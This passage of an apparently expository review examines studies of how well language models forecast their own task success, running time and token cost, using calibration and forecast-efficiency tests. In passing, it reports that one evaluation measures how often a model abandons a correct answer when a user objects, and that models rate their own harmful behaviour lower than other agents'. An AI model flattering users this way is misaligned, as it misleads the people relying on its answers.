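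Barkan and colleagues found that each model usually accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined them otherwise. This is good evidence that the stated probabilities are related to what the models do, although a model that accepts nearly everything would fit a low threshold almost automatically.

They also conclude that the decisions are consistent with maximizing expected utility, where utility is the value the model places on its total profit. Let u(w) be the utility of having w dollars and p the threshold. At the threshold the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

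p · [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) · [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The researchers used this equation to calculate u, and they count the fact that utility always rises with profit as evidence of rationality. But any set of thresholds between 0 and 1 would pass this check, because p and 1 − p are both positive, so if one extra dollar has a positive value, the equation gives every other dollar a positive value too.

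The equation can also give odd results. With a threshold of 75%, it makes each dollar worth a third of the one before, so the fifth is worth 1/81 of the first. Barkan and colleagues interpret high thresholds as risk aversion. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about.

### Confidence that drifts during a task

Estimates for different contracts forecast different events, so a change from one to the next is not a revision. On the software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate on the same task after every step, so those changes are revisions. If a model finished a task early, they carried its last estimate forward, which kept the same tasks in the average at every step and prevented it from shifting because easy tasks had dropped out.

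The martingale property implies that the average estimate should stay about the same from the first step to the last, so the Claude Sonnet models' rising averages violate it. GPT-4o was the only one of the ten models whose average fell substantially towards the actual success rate. Its late estimates were more accurate, but the fall also violates the property, since a rational forecaster would have started lower. Random noise in the answers can't explain either drift, because it largely cancels out over about 500 tasks.

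The Sonnet models' AUROC gives a clue to what went wrong. It rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value, because the models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve and slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks and starts at 60% on all of them. If its estimates rise by 20 points on the tasks it will solve, they must fall by 30 points on the others to keep the average constant, since

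0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0

The Sonnet models' estimates rose in both groups. But several of these models distinguished success from failure much better when they reflected on their finished work, so they seem to have had useful evidence that they did not use in their running estimates. Reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

The number of steps an agent has taken can predict its success better than its stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports tests of small Qwen2.5 agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Among estimates made within the same task, the 7-billion-parameter agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65, while the step count alone had 0.75. An agent that is still searching for a mug after many steps is less likely to succeed. Stated confidence did contain some information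 that the step count didn't, with an AUROC of 0.63 among estimates made at the same step.

### When more information makes the estimate worse

Confidence can also fall during a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes to software than SWE-bench Verified. For each model, one copy wrote the code and a second copy estimated the chance that the first would succeed. The second copy made estimates before the work started, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The researchers also tried a final review in which they told the second copy to look for bugs before making its estimate.

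| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished code, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished code, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The reviewer of the finished code did not see how the other copy had worked, so it lacked some of the information available three quarters of the way through. The martingale property therefore doesn't apply to the last change in the estimates. But a rational forecaster's average estimate should equal the actual success rate whatever information it has, so every estimate in a column should be close to the success rate at the top. With 100 tasks, the standard error of that rate is only 4 to 5 points, so the 55-point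 gap for Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary review is far too large to be chance.

For all three models, the estimates before starting, the ordinary reviews and the searches for bugs had worse Brier scores than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The best of the nine scores was 0.26, for Claude Opus 4.5's search for bugs.

Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during the work on 97% of its tasks, and GPT-5.2 Codex's fell on 71%. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The lower estimates were closer to the truth overall, but they fell almost equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the fall is weak evidence of learning. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

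These estimates drifted in the opposite direction to those of the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Kaddour and colleagues asked the second copy to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working model only for its chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues' tasks were also harder, so there were probably more problems to notice. Neither drift would have happened if the early estimates had accounted for what usually happens later in a task.

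Kaddour and colleagues also report that estimates made before starting separated successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished code, although the reviewer had more information. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AUROC was 0.64 before starting and 0.55 afterwards. More information should not make a rational forecaster worse at this. But the intervals overlap widely, and the difference was not significant for any of the three models, so the result only hints that plausible-looking code misleads reviewers.

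Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell about equally on failures (12 points) and successes (11), which a user could achieve by subtracting a constant. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell more on failures (18 points) than on successes (5), as did Claude Opus 4.5's (16 and 8). This suggests that the search found real problems, though neither difference was statistically significant.

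One possible cause of overconfidence is that models favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks with GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Both models gave GPT-5.2 Codex's code an estimated chance of success about 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5.2 Codex's code did succeed more often over the full set of tasks, by 13 points, so the models may just have recognised better work. Both were still overconfident about both sets of code.

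### Small models and frontier models

Weaker models might be more overconfident because they fail to notice how hard a task is, or because they give much the same estimates as strong models but succeed less often. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) help to separate these explanations in *Blind Spots*. They tested GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, and two models with 9 billion each, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Before each task, the model estimated its chance of success five times, and they averaged the estimates to reduce noise. They measured the actual success rate from up to 32 attempts per task.

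| Model | Easier benchmark: predicted | Actual | Harder benchmark: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

On the easier benchmark, the predictions cover a range of only 9 points, while the success rates cover 31. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, was 16 points less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B, but 13 of those points came from its higher success rate and only 3 from a lower prediction.

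All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark. Their predictions fell by between 80% and 90% as much as their success rates did, which is a fairly good response to the added difficulty, though their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points.

The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The benchmarks contain 100 and 89 tasks, and if the gap between prediction and success has a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, the change in overconfidence has a standard error of about 5 points. A rational forecaster that is unsure how hard a task is would also lower its predictions by less than the success rate falls, because rational forecasts vary less than outcomes. The large overconfidence on both benchmarks is much stronger evidence of a fault than the difference between them.

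GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. On one task involving a web connection with login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The prediction was reasonable for a strong model, but Qwen3.5-9B did not adjust it for its own ability. Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate on other tasks, such as one where it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

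### Whether a model has special knowledge of itself

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than an outsider could, using nine evaluations and 12 model versions. Most of the evaluations measure conduct rather than ability, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. One measures accuracy on exam questions in different subjects. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates under different conditions, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

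The researchers compared these predictions with several alternatives. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an outside analyst and made predictions from the same record of the model's past behaviour. In another, the model answered the same question about capable AI agents in general.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation | Correlation for exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
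| Model about itself, from its own record | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Outside analyst, from the same record | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Model about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Model about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The analyst's advantage is evidence of inefficiency. Of all predictions based on the same information, the conditional expectation has the highest correlation with the outcome. If the analyst gets a higher correlation than the model from the same record, the model has not made the best use of that record. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.19, so the advantage is probably real but may be small.

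The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the analyst may be better at working with numbers than the smaller models in the study, and it also draws on its own training data. Blandfort and Pawar addressed this by keeping the predictor the same and giving it either its own records or another model's. Models did not predict better from their own records. The correlation between a model's predictions and its own behaviour was 0.27, compared with 0.25 for other models' behaviour.

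The models largely find the same exam subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in accuracy is specific to one model. A general theory of what AI finds difficult could therefore predict a model's exam accuracy almost as well as perfect self-knowledge could. The same may be true of coding tasks, in which case a model's predictions could rank tasks well even if the model had no special knowledge of itself.

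Correlation also ignores the overall level of the predictions, which is where studies of overconfidence find the main error. Blandfort and Pawar found that the word "you" affects this level. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when shown the exact questions. On the exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, asking about the model itself raised the prediction. A developer could avoid much of this bias by asking about a generic agent.

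Training a model on its own record is another possible remedy. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on four models, and it improved some predictions. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, so the retrained models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

### Effort ratings that predict failure

A model can also give useful information about its performance that its stated confidence does not reflect. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on problems from 38 tasks in areas such as coding, science and translation. After each answer, the model rated several things from 1 to 10, including the effort the problem took, its own ability to solve the problem and how pleasant the problem was. It always rated its confidence last.

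Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating for each model had an average AUROC 6.7 points higher than confidence for commercial models and 8.9 points higher for open ones. These averages slightly overstate the advantage because they use whichever of the seven ratings turned out best for each model. But adding effort to confidence also improved predictions, which is the more relevant test.

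That test is a version of the regression of errors on known information. For answers that are either right or wrong, it takes the form

log odds of a correct answer = a + b · confidence + c · effort

If the confidence rating already contained all the information in the effort rating, c would be zero. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that adding effort improved the fit for every model, raising McFadden's pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on the standard tasks and up to 0.14 on the harder ones. Pseudo-R² is 0 for a prediction that does no better than the overall success rate and 1 for a perfect one.

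This is an efficiency failure because the effort rating was already in the conversation when the model stated its confidence. The rating was therefore part of the information set, and the model could have used it without any extra insight into its own workings.

Recalibrating the confidence rating would not be enough, because the resulting forecast would be calibrated but inefficient, like the constant 30% rain forecast. Suppose a model gets 75% of the answers it rates 9 out of 10 right, but 90% of those with low effort ratings and 60% of those with high ones. A forecast of 75% for every 9 would be 15 percentage points too low on average when the effort rating is low and 15 points too high when it is high.

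Part of the result may have less serious explanations. If a model rates its confidence at 9 or 10 most of the time, a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10 barely distinguishes between its answers. Noise in the confidence rating can also make a rational forecaster seem to neglect other information. Finally, the models had not seen how effort related to success on these tasks, whereas the regression learned this from the outcomes.

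Better questions about confidence removed the gap for at least one model. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked GPT 5.2 mini to break each problem into steps and give a confidence for each, the AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.89 for its ability rating. Asking for four ranked guesses raised the AUROC for confidence to 0.89. Such methods also improved the AUROC for confidence in the open models they tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, but it remained well below the AUROC for effort ratings.

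The models gave all these ratings after answering, so they were judging finished work rather than predicting success. In a separate test, models could decline hard questions before answering them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it first considered its confidence, it got 35.2% of the questions it chose to answer right, compared with 39.4% when it considered effort instead. A model can raise this percentage just by declining more questions, but considering effort also scored better than considering confidence on a measure that penalises declining questions the model would have got right (0.594 against 0.487).

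The benefit was much smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0% when it considered effort. Its ratings became more informative, but it rarely declined questions when those ratings were low. The most predictive rating also depended on the task. Effort predicted mistakes best on problems that required reasoning. Confidence and ability more often did best on simple factual recall, where a model may be wrong without any sign of difficulty.

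## Models' predictions of running time and cost

Recent models mostly overestimate how long they will take, while underestimating how many tokens they will use. The time estimates are the opposite of what one might expect from a model that is too confident of succeeding.

### Forecasts of running time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three models how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to research projects lasting many hours. In a separate session, each model then did the task with no time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent.

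| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Slope of forecast on running time (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) | 1.12 (0.97 to 1.29) | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.99) |

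The average ratio and the typical miss are geometric means, so predicting half the actual time counts as the same size of error as predicting twice as long. These models overestimate, unlike people, who tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy.

All three models had the same median forecast, so Sol's larger bias seems to come from finishing sooner. The models may base their forecasts on similar estimates of how long such tasks take an AI agent, without adjusting enough for how they work themselves. A steady bias is easy to correct. If Sol's errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, dividing all its forecasts by three would reduce its typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable 5.1's.

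The smaller biases may not be faults. Suppose that, given the information a model has, a task is equally likely to take 4, 10 or 25 minutes. The average is 13 minutes, so 13 is the rational forecast. It is too high two times out of three, and it is 1.3 times the geometric mean, which is 10 minutes. Fable 5.1 and Astra had almost exactly this pattern. Checking them for bias requires their average error in minutes, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not report. Sol's threefold overestimate is probably too large to explain this way.

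### Why a slope near 1 can hide a fault

The slopes in the table come from regressing the log of the forecast f on the log of the running time Y:

log f = a + b log Y + u

A slope near 1 means that forecasts grow roughly in proportion to running times. The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression asks the reverse, how running times vary with forecasts:

log Y = a′ + b′ log f + u, with the null hypothesis a′ = 0 and b′ = 1 together

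In logs, this tests whether the model is right on average in proportional terms. Both slopes have the same covariance on top, but b divides it by the variance of log Y and b′ divides it by the variance of log f. Their product is therefore the squared correlation:

b × b′ = R²

If b is 0.89 and R² is, for illustration, 0.6, then b′ is 0.6/0.89 = 0.67. When one task's forecast is ten times another's, that task takes only about 10^0.67 = 4.7 times as long on average. The forecasts track task length well but are too spread out, so a user could improve them by moving them toward the middle.

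A rational forecaster has b′ = 1, so its b equals R² and falls below 1 whenever any uncertainty remains. Sol and Fable 5.1 both have a b of 0.89, so they would need an R² of 0.89 to pass the slope test. Astra looks like the least cautious of the three. Its b of 1.12 implies a b′ of at most 1/1.12 = 0.89, although the interval for its b extends just below 1.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not report R², but the usual regression formula gives a rough estimate of it from the width of each interval. If t is the slope divided by its standard error and n is the number of tasks, then

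R² = t² / (t² + n − 2)

This gives about 0.51 for Sol, 0.46 for Astra and 0.56 for Fable 5.1, so their reverse slopes would be 0.57, 0.41 and 0.63. All three would probably fail the test. But each model gave only one forecast per task, so some of the extra spread may be noise.

Research on human cost estimates has the same problem. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, found that studies report larger percentage overruns on larger projects when they measure size by actual cost, but smaller overruns or no change when they measure it by estimated cost. The choice of measure can reverse the advice to managers, who know only the estimated cost in advance.

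### Flat forecasts and extra information

An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used only ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually predicted something near 90 minutes, and their forecasts hardly varied with the task (b = 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, but it seems to have been lucky that its usual guess was close to its usual running time.

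The slopes in the main experiment are much higher, perhaps partly because the tasks were more varied. A model could get a high slope across 18 benchmarks just by predicting a minute or two for every exam question and an hour for every software project, even if its predictions did not separate long tasks from short ones within any benchmark.

In another experiment on ProgramBench, Opus 5 and Sol made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the documentation, then with tools to explore the program. The extra information did not improve either model's calibration. Sol's forecast times became systematically longer, a predictable drift that violates the martingale property.

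### Earlier models and shorter tasks

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four older models on 68 tasks that each took between 1 and 90 seconds, such as writing a short program or summarising a text. The two commercial models typically overestimated how long tasks would take, with a median ratio of estimated to actual time of 6.11 for GPT-5 and 3.60 for GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78. The paper's report that estimates were four to seven times too high therefore describes only the commercial models.

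OLMo3-7B's errors also depended on task difficulty. Its estimates were 1.79 times the actual time on easy tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. Difficulty is at least partly visible in the task description, so this pattern is better evidence of inefficiency than one found by sorting tasks by their actual running time.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of 11 pairs chosen because the task labelled harder finished sooner. He concludes that it relied on apparent difficulty instead of knowledge of its own speed. But a rational forecaster that used difficulty as a generally reliable clue would also fail on these pairs. On randomly chosen pairs, where simple clues usually worked, the models were nearly perfect.

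### Estimating time after the work is done

Models can estimate elapsed time well when they have evidence of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three models how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. When Sol had the full session, including timestamps and the durations of tool calls, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without the time cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Astra's and Fable 5.1's rose to about 2.6. Exam questions, which offer few clues to elapsed time, accounted for most of Sol's and Astra's error. Excluding these questions, the typical error was a factor of 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

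In Garikaparthi's study, GPT-4o overestimated some running times and underestimated others when it had no time cues. It estimated 42 seconds for single answers that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for longer tasks that used tools and had taken 10 minutes. It may simply have given a plausible-sounding number in both cases.

### Forecasts of token use

Users usually pay by the token, so a forecast of token use is also a forecast of cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to estimate how many tokens they would need for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Before estimating, the models could explore the code and run existing tests, but not fix anything. Every model tended to underestimate its token use, especially its use of input tokens (the text a model reads).

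Input tokens are hard to forecast because an agent rereads its growing conversation every time it calls the model. If the conversation starts with L tokens and each call adds g, then n calls read

nL + g × n(n − 1) / 2

With L = 5,000 and g = 2,000, 20 calls read 480,000 tokens and 40 calls read 1.76 million. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the total by 3.7, so a model that expects slightly too few calls can underestimate the cost badly.

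The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens (the text it writes). Bai and colleagues also note that predictions of input tokens stayed in a narrow range while actual use grew into the millions. With a correlation of 0.39, a rational forecaster's predictions would vary only 39% as much as the outcomes, so a narrow range is not in itself a fault. Predictions that are too low on average are much better evidence of a fault.

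The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the answers. Bai and colleagues removed it for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still followed the instructions without it. Both then underestimated even more, so the example had reduced their bias rather than caused it. Their correlations also fell, to between 0.12 and 0.21.

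Asking a model for an estimate can also be expensive. The estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2 and about 32% as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than twice as much for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' forecasts with those of a statistical predictor trained on past runs and found that the models were too sure of their estimates. The ranges the models gave before starting work should have contained the actual total 90% of the time, but contained it only 52.7% of the time. The predictor's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time.

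Before starting tasks on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts of its token use were off by an average of 152,000 tokens, compared with 144,000 for the predictor. When the forecasts were updated during the work, the errors fell to 126,000 for the model and 80,000 for the predictor. The model had access to its own progress but seems to have used it less effectively. However, the predictor had also learned from earlier runs that weren't available to the model, so its smaller error doesn't prove that the model used its information poorly.

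### Estimates of the remaining budget

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict, partway through a task, how much more they will need. They recorded five models working in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a search task, software repair and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own record up to each turn and asked it to give a range for the resources it would still need, or to state that success was impossible. The ranges were in tokens, except in the warehouse, where they were for money, time and storage space.

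When a range missed the actual cost, it was more often too low than too high in all 20 combinations of model and setting. This evidence of bias is stronger because costs often have a long upper tail. With such a tail, a forecaster that gets the average right should be too high more often than too low, as in the example with the 13-minute forecast.

A model that underestimates the remaining cost throughout a task also violates the martingale property. Its forecast of the total cost is what it has spent so far plus what it still expects to spend. If the second amount is too low on average at every stage, the forecast of the total must keep rising on average as the work goes on.

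Lin and colleagues also conclude that models predict failure too late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. But looking only at failed runs would make even a rational forecaster seem too optimistic. The models' warnings were still useful. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

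### Why time estimates are too high

Models may base their forecasts on how long tasks take people, which their training data often describes. They seem to have some ability to estimate human working time, since Anthropic found that Claude's estimates showed "promising accuracy" on a set of software tasks.

To test whose time the models were estimating, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long for the professional as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Changing "complete" to "finish" altered the forecasts by only about 10%, so sensitivity to wording alone does not explain the difference. For one very large program, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person.

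The models were therefore not simply reporting human times, but they might still start from a human time and reduce it too little. On short tasks, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person, while on long ones they predicted that they would be about ten times faster. Reducing human times too little would explain why GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave such long estimates for tasks that took seconds.

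Models may also lack information about how fast they generate text. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another, and that the prompt doesn't specify which one the model is running on. If a model lacks this information, misjudging its speed is not irrational. A wrong assumption about speed also produces errors in the same direction on every task, so 68 overestimates may reflect one such assumption rather than 68 separate mistakes.

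Caution is a less convincing explanation. A model might overestimate time because overruns seem worse than finishing early, but it should then overestimate tokens too. GPT-5 overestimated its running time in Garikaparthi's study but underestimated its token use in the study by Bai and colleagues. However, the tasks were very different, and a model could be cautious about deadlines but not about cost.

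A better test would ask one model to predict its running time, its output tokens and how long a person would take on the same tasks. Exam questions answered without tools would be the simplest case, because running time is then roughly the number of output tokens multiplied by the seconds per token. Suppose a model forecasts 60 seconds and 1,000 tokens, but takes 20 seconds and uses 1,500 tokens. It has underestimated its tokens by a third, but the time per token implied by its forecast is 4.5 times the actual figure.

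On longer tasks, the researcher could regress the error on the forecast and the model's estimate H of a person's time:

log Y − log f = a + b log f + c log H + u

A negative c would mean that the forecasts rely too much on human time. The researcher could also tell the model its measured speed on a random half of the tasks. If this removed most of the bias, the model's ignorance of its speed would be the main cause. To test for caution, the researcher could state in some prompts that overestimates are as bad as underestimates, which should lead a cautious model to give shorter forecasts.
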